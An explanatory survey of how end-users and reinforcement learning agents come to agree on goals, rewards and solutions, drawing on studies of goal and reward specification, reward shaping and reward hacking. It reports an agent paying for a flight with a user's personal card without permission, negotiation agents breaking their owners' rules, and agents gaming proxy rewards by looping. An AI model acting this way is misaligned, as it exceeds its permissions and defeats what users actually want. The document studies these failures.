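# How end-users and reinforcement learning agents come to agree on goals and solutions

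## What must a user and a reinforcement learning agent agree on?

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Games suit these methods well because they come with a score. Most other tasks, such as answering email or tidying a kitchen, have no built-in score, so a person has to tell the agent what to achieve, and the agent then works out how to do it.

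The end-user is the person the agent works for, and may know nothing about how the agent works inside. The objective is what someone has told the agent to achieve. It can be a goal, which describes the end states the user wants, or a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. Either kind of objective may fail to express what the user wants. Even if the objective is good, the agent may meet it in a way the user would have refused.

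*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines the agent alignment problem as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". On this account, a solution is a policy (a way of choosing actions) whose behaviour fits those intentions, and the environment alone can never determine which policy that is. The paper deliberately considers only one agent and one user, and leaves aside whose preferences should count. Long and Chilton (2026) observe in *SPEAR* that definitions based on intention are still common in machine learning, but find them too static for agents that people use every day. Users often do not know what they want until they see what the system produces, and they change their minds afterwards.

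### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. At each step, the agent observes the state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy assigns an action to every state.

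To compare policies one adds up the rewards they bring, counting later rewards for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the return from the first step onward as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, and the one after that by γ². A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and a task can have several optimal policies. The solution to a task is an optimal policy or the course of action it produces.

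Suppose a robot has to bring coffee to a user's desk. It can go straight across a rug, which takes three steps, or round the rug, which takes five. It earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the desk and nothing before that, and the discount factor is 0.9. The reward is worth 0.9² = 0.81 if it comes on the third step and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 if it comes on the fifth, so the optimal policy crosses the rug.

If the robot receives a penalty c for being on the rug, which happens on its second step, the return of the short route drops to 0.81 − 0.9c. The robot then goes round once c exceeds 0.171, because the short route's return falls below 0.656. For a user whose dislike of the rug corresponds to c = 0.5, the short route is worth only 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36. If nobody has told the robot about the rug, it will still take the short route, even if it has learned its task perfectly. The reward function that would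 express what she wants, including the rug penalty, is called the true reward, and the one the robot has is called the proxy reward.

Nobody in this example asked the robot to be quick. It hurries because of the discount factor γ, which few end-users will have heard of, let alone chosen. Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the return finite when a task has no end, and it puts more weight on early rewards, so that agents reach their goals sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. The robot changes its route at a rug penalty of γ(1 − γ²), which is the 0.171 above when γ = 0.9 and about 0.02 when γ = 0.99. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot therefore crosses the rug at γ = 0.9 and goes round it at γ = 0.99, although the rewards are identical.

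Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues that people choose every part of the problem that textbooks treat as given. They decide that the problem is worth solving with reinforcement learning, pick the states, actions and reward, choose a learning method and perhaps build a simulator, judge whether the result is fit for use, and maintain it once it runs. Some of these choices settle the solution before learning starts. If the robot's only actions are "deliver by the shortest path" and "wait", no reward function will get it to go round the rug.

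Taylor also tabulates which people are useful in each phase of a project. Laypeople appear in only one phase, where they help the agent while it learns, for example by praising or criticising its actions or by choosing the better of two attempts. Murphy writes that sequential decision making relies on "the user" to define the reward function. If Taylor's table is roughly right, that user is usually an engineer or a subject expert, and the end-user has to reach agreement with an agent whose problem other people have already defined.

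### Goal, solution and world

Leike and colleagues divide the problem into "What?" and "How?". The agent first learns what the user wants, as a reward function, from the user's feedback, and then learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) make almost the same distinction for software whose users describe the outcome they want, instead of giving a command for each operation as in older software. They call the two parts specification alignment (what to do) and process alignment (how to do it), and add evaluation alignment, which covers the user's ability to check and understand the output. Someone who asks a coding assistant for a to-do app may agree with it on every feature but still object to the programming libraries it picks.

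A disagreement over the goal is the simpler case, as when the user wants her coffee in the meeting room but the robot is rewarded for reaching the desk. In a disagreement over the solution, both aim at the desk, but she objects to the robot crossing the rug. Long and Chilton give an example with higher stakes. A user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent pays with the user's personal card, which it finds saved on the booking page, and reports that the flight is booked. The flight was suitable, but the agent had assumed that permission to book it included permission to decide who pays.

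Mathematically, a disagreement over the solution can be treated as a disagreement over a goal with some details missing. Adding the rug and the credit card to the reward function removes the disagreement, and the penalty c does exactly that. This is less convincing as advice, because the user would have to think of every such detail beforehand, and because she often wants the agent to do things that she would not have thought of. Leike and colleagues cite Move 37 of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in the program's favour. They compare it with agents that score well by exploiting a bug in their simulator. Both kinds of behaviour are surprising and raise the score. Requiring the agent to act as its user would have acted excludes both, and on their view only the user's intentions can distinguish them.

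A user and an agent may also disagree about how the world works, and this often causes what looks like one of the other two kinds of disagreement. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. A person who does not know this asks it to carry a block and expects it to pick the block up, move, and put it down. After picking up the block, the robot also tucks in its arm before it moves. The person and the robot have the same goal and starting point, but the robot's best plan looks wasteful to the person. Learning that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan optimal in the person's model too.

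A false belief can also make the objective itself wrong. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has confused the switches writes a reward function that she believes will lead to the safe state, but it leads to the unsafe one. Asking her to reconsider the reward will not help while she is still confused, because any reward function that produced the safe outcome would look wrong to her. The coffee drinker may be in a similar position. If she believes that the direct path runs along the hall, she will not think of adding a rug penalty.

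Mechergui and Sreedharan had made a more general claim a year earlier, in *Goal Alignment* (2023). They argue that the gap between what users expect of an agent and what it does is a main cause of misalignment, and that research has paid too much attention to the awkwardness of reward functions. Users may know less about the task than the agent, reason less well about what the agent will do, or lack a common vocabulary with it. The claim is plausible, but they support it with argument and constructed cases, which cannot show what share of real failures begins this way.

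False beliefs can also mislead an agent that infers the goal from a person's choices. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot on a grid with a treasure that a person wants it to reach quickly. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, and therefore prefers to see it step left. An agent that knows the real grid, and assumes that the person does too, concludes that there must be a large reward on the left. This error depends on how the agent interprets choices, and Marklund and Van Roy propose an interpretation that separates goals from beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) reports the same problem with demonstrations. A standard method could not recover the reward function of users who misjudged how a system responds to them, but it could once it had an estimate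 of their beliefs.

### Correct, underspecified and overspecified objectives

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, supply exact terms for the ways in which an objective can miss, as groundwork for a study of whether people without training can write one. They restrict themselves to tasks without chance. Their starting point is a trace τ, the sequence of states and actions that the user has in mind, and a domain D, which is everything in the Markov decision process apart from the reward. For an objective O:

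- O is correct for τ if some optimal solution of the problem ⟨D, O⟩ produces τ. Otherwise it is misspecified.
- O is underspecified if other optimal solutions produce traces different from τ.
- O is overspecified if it is not underspecified and a smaller correct objective exists that is not underspecified either. The size of a goal is the number of facts in it. The size of a reward function is the number of non-zero entries, where each entry belongs to a pair of a fact and an action.

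The coffee robot gives an example of each. Suppose arrival and the rug are the only things anyone can score, and the robot can also stand still and earn nothing. The arrival reward is still 1 and the discount factor is still 0.9.

| Rug penalty c | Return across the rug | Return round it | Robot's choice | For a user who wants the short route | For a user who wants the rug spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
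| 0 | 0.81 | 0.656 | across | correct | misspecified |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.656 | across | correct, overspecified | misspecified |
| 0.171 | 0.656 | 0.656 | either | correct, underspecified | correct, underspecified |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.656 | round | misspecified | correct |

At c = 0.1 the penalty is too small to change the robot's route, so the robot still crosses the rug. That suits a user who wants speed, but not one who added the penalty to protect the rug. At c = 0.171 the two routes tie exactly, and arbitrary details of the learning algorithm determine which one the robot takes.

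Rani and colleagues call that tied objective correct for both users, even though one of them will be disappointed, because they ask only whether the intended trace is among the optimal ones. Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Expectation Alignment* uses a stricter test, under which a reward function is misspecified if any optimal policy fails the user's expectations. The stricter test is better for end-users because they have no say in which optimal policy the agent finds.

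Underspecification can lead to behaviour that the user never expected. Overspecification is milder, but it can rule out good solutions. For example, a user who scored every tile of the way round would get her route but miss a quicker one through a second door she had forgotten about.

The rug is harder to protect with a goal than with a reward function. Given the goal "cup on the desk", a planner finds the shortest plan, which crosses the rug. Rani and colleagues prove that a reward function can specify some behaviours that no goal can, but their proof uses a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so specifies almost nothing. The rug penalty is a better example. A goal can still protect the rug if the state also records whether the robot has ever touched it, because the goal can then require the cup on the desk and the rug untouched. Conversely, any correct goal becomes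 a correct reward function if the agent receives a positive reward for ending the task in a goal state and nothing otherwise, because the discount then makes it take the shortest way there.

### An agent that sells a camera

All these definitions assume that the user knows which trace she wants. In *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment*, Goyal, Chang and Terry (2024) studied people who had to work out what they wanted. They interviewed ten employees of a technology company in the United States, all of whom knew roughly what an agent is and had been unhappy with a past deal on an online marketplace. The researchers had built buyer and seller agents by writing instructions for a language model, and did no reinforcement learning themselves. The seller's agent had to sell a used Nikon camera within price limits and shipping rules, and was allowed to call in its owner.

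The researchers chose six common failures from more than 30 simulated negotiations and asked each participant to read a transcript of each one and comment aloud. In the first, the agent kept to its limits but bargained badly. In the second, it sold for slightly less than the minimum. In the third, it agreed to a phone call or to shipping, which the rules forbade. In the fourth, it accepted a professional negotiator on the buyer's side, which no rule mentioned. In the fifth, it stopped replying when the buyer turned out to be an agent too. In the last, it opened a side channel to its owner to ask what to do next, which some participants would have welcomed.

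Everyone wanted the camera sold at a good price, but Goyal and colleagues found six matters on which owner and agent still have to align. One is knowledge of the world. Before it starts, the agent should find out about scratches and warranty, and whether the owner can get to the meeting place by subway. Another is how much the agent may decide on its own. One participant called the sale below the minimum price "breaking the rules and unacceptable", while another was satisfied with it because they saw negotiation as malleable. On strategy, several participants wanted a price that moves with demand, as on Airbnb, and others wanted the agent to tell them first what a fair price would be.

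Reputation was the closest thing to an unstated goal. Marketplaces publish ratings, and one experienced seller feared having to back out of a deal that her agent had made: "I do not want it to make me look stupid." Participants also disagreed about whether it was ethical to hide that the agent is a bot. Most thought the agent should disclose it, but two worried that buyers would then look for the agent's weaknesses, and one of the two said they would not disclose it. The last matter was when the agent should contact its owner, and about what. Some participants wanted to follow the negotiation in real time, some wanted a say only when the agent had to go beyond its instructions, and some did not want to hear from it until it was done. The same person may want more involvement on some occasions than on others. One participant expected to take part in every conversation about selling a house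 but was content to leave a camera to the agent.

Ten colleagues reading about an imaginary sale, in transcripts chosen because something had gone wrong, can show what sort of thing matters to people, but not how much it matters. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) gives figures for one item on the list, how the agent involves its user. Thirty students and professionals, who also already knew such systems, compared agents across 14 scenarios. They preferred the agent with the correct action or response in 92.2% of comparisons. When the work was equally good, they chose the agent that stepped in as much or as little as they liked in 88.3% of comparisons.

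All ten of Goyal's participants also acknowledged that they could not imagine in advance the situations their agent might meet. They therefore could not have written adequate instructions, even with unlimited patience. They wanted the agent to propose boundaries and sensible defaults that they could correct. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the agent could rehearse the negotiation in simulation, see where things might go wrong, and ask its owner about those problems before the real negotiation starts.

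## Can people without training state a goal or a reward correctly?

A user may know exactly what behaviour she wants and still write an objective that produces something else. Two groups of researchers studied this in 2025. They asked ordinary people to express a behaviour in a form an agent could use. The researchers chose the behaviour, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted.

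### Four ways to program a household robot

In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 409 people program a simulated robot in a four-room home. About a third had some programming experience, and 7.6% had any experience with reinforcement learning. Participants dragged blocks labelled with short phrases, such as "go to the playroom", into place on the screen. The study randomly assigned each person one of four methods and three of ten tasks.

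With the step-by-step method, people put actions in order and could add loops and conditions. With if-then rules, they wrote an unordered set of reactions to events. With the goals-only method, they described the result they wanted and gave each goal a high, medium or low priority. The software turned those priorities into rewards of 5, 3 and 1, so people didn't have to choose the numbers themselves. With the last method, they specified most of a Markov decision process by giving the goals and the states and actions that the robot should consider while learning.

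The tasks included delivering coffee to a person who might be in any room, clearing toys out of the kitchen, and keeping away from someone who wanders around the house. If a task's starting situation varied, the researchers ran each program five times and counted it as correct only if it worked every time.

| Method | Correct programs | Average length in blocks | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
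| Step by step | 72.35% | 6.17 | 67.89 |
| If-then rules | 67.89% | 10.24 | 68.94 |
| Goals only | 59.93% | 2.84 | 61.56 |
| Full decision process | 50.68% | 8.65 | 54.47 |

In Ayalew and colleagues' study, step-by-step programs were correct 12 percentage points more often than goals-only programs, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). Their description of performance with goals only as "similar" to that with the two established methods is therefore too generous. The 8-point gap between goals and if-then rules was not significant, but that does not show that the two are equally good. Goals-only programs were less than half as long as step-by-step ones, yet took people about as long to write (5.28 minutes against 4.75).

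To see where goals help, the researchers compared pairs of tasks that differ in one feature. Goals came out ahead in one comparison, where a toy could start in any room. People using goals were correct more often than people using if-then rules, though not significantly more often than people writing steps. This makes sense, because "the toy is in the playroom" covers every starting room. When the start or the end of a task was uncertain, goals did neither better nor worse than the established methods. The researchers nevertheless say in their discussion that goals outperformed both methods.

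Even the claim that goals hold up well under difficulty rests on weak evidence. Three of the comparisons use the same easy task, moving coffee or mail from the porch to the kitchen. People using goals did badly on it, and that one poor result makes any drop on the harder tasks look smaller in all three comparisons.

Of the 50 people who handed in a wrong goals-only program, 17 wrote a goal for every intermediate step. Another 15 did not order their goals clearly in the one task that needed priorities. Ten wrote a goal that made sense to a person but did not work for the robot, which perceives only the room it is in and remembers nothing. It can confirm that the kitchen is free of toys only while it is in the kitchen, a limit that someone looking at a plan of the whole house has no reason to think of.

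People got the full decision process wrong for a different reason. About half of those who did had left out states or actions that the robot needed. It therefore seems sensible that laypeople have no part in framing the problem in Taylor's table.

### Goals against scores

Rani and colleagues directly compared goals with reward functions. Fifteen people, most of whom had never taken a course in artificial intelligence, watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to recharge while carrying a passenger. Each task involved six or seven facts and four or five actions, and nothing happened by chance.

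After each video, participants had to write an objective that would produce the behaviour they had seen. For a goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward function, they filled in a table with a score for each pair of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. The researchers then computed the best behaviour under those scores and compared it with the video.

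The researchers expected goals to be easier to state correctly than reward functions, but found the reverse. Only 17.8% of goals were correct (8 of 45), compared with 46.7% of reward functions (21 of 45). Most of the wrong goals included a fact that was true for only part of the video. For example, a participant would list "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put it down by the end. No plan could achieve such a goal, because every fact in a goal has to be true at the same moment. Including the same step in a reward function can be harmless, because the points for picking the suitcase up are added to the points for putting it down.

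Four of the 21 correct reward functions were underspecified, so some other behaviour would have scored equally well. These four would probably fail Mechergui and Sreedharan's stricter test. Excluding them lowers the share correct to 37.8%, still about twice the figure for goals.

The gap closed in two follow-up studies. In the first, new videos marked each fact as it became false, and five people wrote a total of 15 goals and 15 reward functions. Eleven goals (73.3%) and ten reward functions (66.7%) were correct. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have arisen because viewers did not notice, or did not take into account, that a fact had stopped being true.

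In the second follow-up, 15 people did only a version of the suitcase task and scored facts but not actions. Goals and rewards were each correct 66.7% of the time. Rani and colleagues conclude that including actions had helped people write rewards. Their results do not support this, because people wrote correct rewards more often without actions, and the set of tasks had also changed.

The samples are very small, and each person in the main study gave three answers of each kind. The study gives some reason to doubt the common assumption that laypeople are better at stating goals than rewards, at least in tasks with few facts, but it does not establish that they are better at stating rewards.

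In the main study, 87% of participants found goals easier to specify than reward functions, and 73% found them more intuitive. They took an average of 82 seconds to specify a goal and 149 seconds to specify a reward function, and rated the mental demand at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for reward functions. They also rated their own performance higher with goals (14.2 against 10.2), although 37 of their 45 goals were wrong. An agent could not have relied on their confidence to judge whether a goal was correct.

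Most correct answers specified more than necessary, although Rani and colleagues had also expected people to leave things out. Only two goals and one reward function in the main study were both correct and minimal, and every correct answer in the follow-ups was overspecified.

A separate group of 15 people did the task in reverse, choosing which of three videos matched a given objective. They were right for 93.3% of goals and 91.1% of reward functions, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because choosing from three videos is much easier than filling in a table. Still, someone who cannot write a reward function may well be able to recognise the behaviour it leads to.

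### People describe the steps

Many people in both studies made the same mistake. The researchers asked them to state the agent's goal as an end state, but they gave a solution instead, describing how to get there.

Users who state an objective as a list of steps also build their beliefs about the world into it. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) gives the example of a nurse who tells a robot to fetch medication, go to room 1201 and hand the medication to the patient. The robot meets the patient in the corridor, but if it follows the instructions literally, it goes on to the empty room and then comes back.

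Li and Porfirio had 61 people instruct a simulated hospital robot, first in their own words and then by arranging actions on a timeline. They gave 30 of these people the desired result: the patient must have ibuprofen and a doctor must have an X-ray file. This result specifies no order, yet 77% of the group used words such as "then" or "after" in their instructions, compared with 23% of the people who chose their own task. The comparison is rough because the two groups took part one after the other, without random assignment.

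A program then removed every action that the robot could have worked out itself. This cut the timelines by about half, from 9.5 actions to 4.5 in the group with the set task. The extra steps did little harm while the hospital stayed the same. When the researchers moved the objects around, the robot needed an average of 25.1 steps to carry out the original timelines, up from 22.3. It needed only 17.8 for the shortened versions, in which users could also specify that only an action's result mattered. People could enter only actions in the timeline, so their free-text instructions are better evidence of whether they habitually give steps.

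However, people had included some of the steps for a reason. Of the people with their own tasks, 40% put back at least one action that the program had removed. One participant in the other group wanted the patient to get the medication before the staff got their files. Another did not trust the robot and wrote that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me". A planner can identify which steps are unnecessary for reaching the goal, but not which of those the user wants anyway.

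People seem to state a goal readily when it is shorter to say than the steps. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 15 videos of a robot at work to 50 students with no robotics experience, and asked how they would request the same thing from another person. For a single movement, 82% of the requests named the action. When several movements followed a simple rule, such as putting all the black objects in the bin, 58% of the requests described the desired result. For jobs such as clearing up toys, 55% gave only the purpose.

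These students were addressing a person, which probably matters too. Xu and Wu chose this setup because they suspected that people speak to robots more literally and procedurally. A study of 12 users in *SkillComposer* (2026), which presents a system for programming robots in plain language, is consistent with this. Participants tended to start with broad instructions that covered several objects. With a simpler comparison system, they gradually switched to step-by-step commands, and one remarked, "I have to kind of program a little bit."

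Users have good reason to describe the steps to present-day robots, even though this hides their goal. Xu and Wu also tested three models that turn camera images and spoken-style instructions into movements, using 120 simulated tasks. The best of them succeeded in 38.0% of attempts when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination. Success fell to 33.5% when the instruction described the result and to 22.8% when it gave only the purpose.

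A language model could translate a user's ordinary request into a reward function for the agent. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) presents one such method, EARS. A language model reads a description of the objective and judges which behaviours fit it better, and EARS builds a reward function from those judgements. In nearly all the tests, this reward function was closer to the true reward than one a language model wrote directly from the description.

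However, the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, working from the true reward and imitating what a user might say. The test therefore shows that a good description can be translated correctly, but gives little evidence about whether users would supply one. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them, so their omissions are not random.

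A fluent answer can also hide what the user's question left out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines three agents that search for information and write up the answer. Given a vague question, they may answer a broader or different one, with citations, and usually do not mention that anything was missing from the question.

### What goals and rewards can express

Some behaviour cannot be specified as a goal, however carefully the user writes it. If a user wants the coffee robot to take a detour but the state does not record the route, no goal will produce the detour, because a shorter plan without it ends in the same state. A reward function can produce the detour, and not only trivially, by making every policy optimal, as in Rani and colleagues' proof.

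*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) constructs a reward that makes a policy optimal exactly when it takes only permitted actions. In each state, the permitted actions get a reward of 0 and all others get −1. For example, a robot has to take a detour to act optimally if the only action permitted in each state is the one that follows the detour.

This needs a separate number for every pair of state and action, which is more than the score tables in the user study allowed. It also requires the user to know the right action in every state, so she has to specify the whole policy herself and the agent has nothing left to work out.

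The same paper proves that every set of optimal policies amounts to a list of permitted actions for each state, from which the agent may choose freely. A reward function therefore cannot make the right choice in one state depend on the choice in another. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot that should always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then north and east are both permitted everywhere, so a robot that zigzags between them is also optimal.

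Their second example has two states and two actions, and it is easy to check with a little algebra. Imagine a robot that goes back and forth between the kitchen and the office, and can play music or stay silent in each. The user wants music in exactly one of the two rooms and does not mind which. Let x be the total discounted reward that music in the kitchen adds compared with silence, and let y be the same for the office. The four policies then differ as follows:

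- Silence in both rooms adds 0.
- Music only in the kitchen adds x.
- Music only in the office adds y.
- Music in both rooms adds x + y.

Both policies she wants must get more reward than silence, so x and y must both be positive. But then x + y is larger than either, so the robot plays music in both rooms. No choice of rewards or discount factor avoids this.

These results concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation. If the state also records whether the robot played music in the last room, the problem disappears, as it did with the rug. But end-users will rarely think to add that record.

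Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that takes a list of acceptable policies and either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They applied it to random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable reward function. They prove that a task can have a correct reward function in each of several environments but no single function that is correct in all of them. A company that sells the same robot to many households might run into this problem.

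None of this explains why people wrote wrong goals and reward functions in Rani and colleagues' user study, because every behaviour in the study had both a correct goal and a correct reward function.

### Experts make mistakes too

Stating a reward correctly is difficult even for people with training. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. It should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible.

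The participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise works, but 97% of participants chose something more elaborate, usually to help the agent learn faster, and 53% ended up with a reward function that did not express the task.

Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, which showed where many of the errors came from. Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking is sensible, but the agent adds up rewards over time, so its best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards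 accumulating.

The experts' share of wrong answers is close to that of Rani and colleagues' untrained participants, whose reward functions were incorrect 53.3% of the time, but this is a coincidence. The experts had a harder task, which included chance events and required a reward that worked wherever the food and water were.

Most of the experts relied on trial and error. They tried four reward functions on average, and in a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. Trial and error led participants to overfit the reward to the particular algorithm and settings they were using. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had passed over another of their own attempts that did clearly better with at least one standard learning algorithm.

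The other weakness of a trial is that it tests only one situation. Of the final reward functions, 83% were valid when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners. Someone who tested only the easier layout could have watched the agent do everything right and had no reason to change the reward.

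## What does learning do with an objective that is slightly wrong?

Most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study added something to their reward to help the agent learn faster. A coffee robot that earns a reward only at the desk has to complete a whole delivery by chance before it learns anything. So its user might add a bonus of 0.3 for picking up the cup, which the robot has to do anyway.

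Suppose that this user does not mind the rug. Picking up the cup is the first of the three steps, so the quickest delivery is now worth 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.11. But if the robot can also put the cup down again, it can collect the bonus on every second step forever. Each bonus counts for 0.9² = 0.81 times as much as the one before, which gives a total of

0.3 + 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.81² + … = 0.3/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.58

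The optimal policy is now to stand at the coffee machine and repeatedly pick the cup up and put it down, so the user never gets her coffee.

A robot that moved at random would deliver about as often with the bonus as without it. But as the robot gets better at maximising its reward, the loop increasingly replaces the delivery. Researchers call this reward hacking, where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor results by the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

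With a smaller bonus, such as 0.1, the robot would still have delivered the coffee, because the loop is worth more than the delivery only if the bonus exceeds 1 − γ², which is 0.19 here. At γ = 0.99 the limit drops to about 0.02, and with a bonus of 0.3 the loop is worth 15.1 and a delivery 1.28. If a user settled on a bonus of 0.1 after watching the robot behave well, and an engineer later raised γ to give future rewards more weight, the robot could stop delivering her coffee.

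### A hint that the robot cannot exploit

There is a way to give the same hint safely. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that the designer should give every state a number, called its potential, and pay the agent for changes in it. A move from state s to state s′ earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential. Let Φ be 1/3 while the robot holds the cup and 0 otherwise, including after the delivery. Picking up the cup still pays 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. Putting it down now costs 1/3, and because this comes one step later, it counts for 0.3. The loop earns nothing.

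| Behaviour | No hint | Plain bonus of 0.3 | Potential-based hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver across the rug | 0.81 | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| Deliver round the rug | 0.656 | 0.956 | 0.656 |
| Pick up and put down forever | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

The returns in the last column match those without a hint because the extra payments cancel. Over a path of T steps, the potential of each state along the way enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Only the two ends remain:

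γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is zero wherever a task ends, every path from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement of this result. Single steps in a loop can still add reward, as picking up the cup does here, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

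Ng and his co-authors also proved a partial converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change of this kind, apart from rescaling the rewards, may make a worse policy optimal. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another explanation of why the hint is safe. For several common learning methods, the hint has the same effect as giving the agent rough initial estimates of how good its actions are, which experience then corrects.

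Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of hint on small grids. An agent that saw only the squares around it had to find the single gap in a wall or in a strip of deadly lava. When the agent got a plain bonus for every step closer to the goal, it went round in loops and did not learn the task in any of 20 training runs. The same distance information in potential-based form gave final success rates of 97% with the wall and 61% with the lava.

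But agents with no hint did about as well, with success rates of 100% and 76%. Straight-line distance is a poor guide when something stands in the way. A potential based on the shortest walkable route raised the success rate with the lava to 93%.

The guarantee also covers only which policies are optimal, not what happens during learning. With the straight-line potential, the agent died in 53% of early training episodes with the lava, compared with 23% without a hint. The potential was negative everywhere except where an episode ended, so stepping into the lava halfway to the goal brought an immediate reward of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step forward. The total reward over the episode was no higher, but an agent has to learn that.

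Nor can a potential repair the reward it is added to, such as one that ignores the rug.

### Means mistaken for ends

The cup bonus pays the robot for a means as though it were an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how little of this it takes to ruin the result. Their example has three states, and in each the agent can try to move on or stay:

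- The common state brings a reward of 0. An attempt to move on succeeds only with a small probability ε.
- The instrumental goal brings −1. From here the agent can move on at once, or stay as long as it likes.
- The terminal goal brings a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The human wants the highest average reward per step. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. No policy has a higher average than always moving on.

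Suppose the proxy reward gives the instrumental goal +1 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. A full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the worst any policy can get. Even a proxy reward of 0.2 at the instrumental goal, a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal, would keep it there.

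To state this generally, Marklund and his co-authors use the value of a state, written V. It measures how much more than the average an agent can expect to earn from that state onwards if it acts optimally. A means has a high value even when it brings no reward itself. They say that a proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward and β is above 0 and at most 1. They prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the agent ends up with an average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. With the numbers above, a β of about 0.06 suffices.

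The loss is so severe because, in this environment, the agent cannot often visit the states with high reward, but it can often visit other states that have a high value and bring rewards well below average. The coffee task is similar, because a delivery ends it while the robot can pick up the cup any number of times. If the robot could instead start a new round every six steps, deliveries would be worth 1.11/(1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 2.37. It would then keep delivering coffee, even with the bonus of 0.3 that had kept it at the machine.

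Learning a reward from people's choices can produce such a mixture without anyone writing it by hand. In a common method, a person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the software treats the one she prefers as the one with more reward. But people also consider where a clip leaves the agent. If both clips start in the same state and last one step, only their end states differ, and she picks the clip whose end state she expects to lead to more reward later. The software then records that expected future reward as reward earned in the clip.

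Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this sort that link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. This is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example, if ε is small, it leads to the worst outcome once M exceeds roughly 1. Longer clips produce a blend of reward and value instead.

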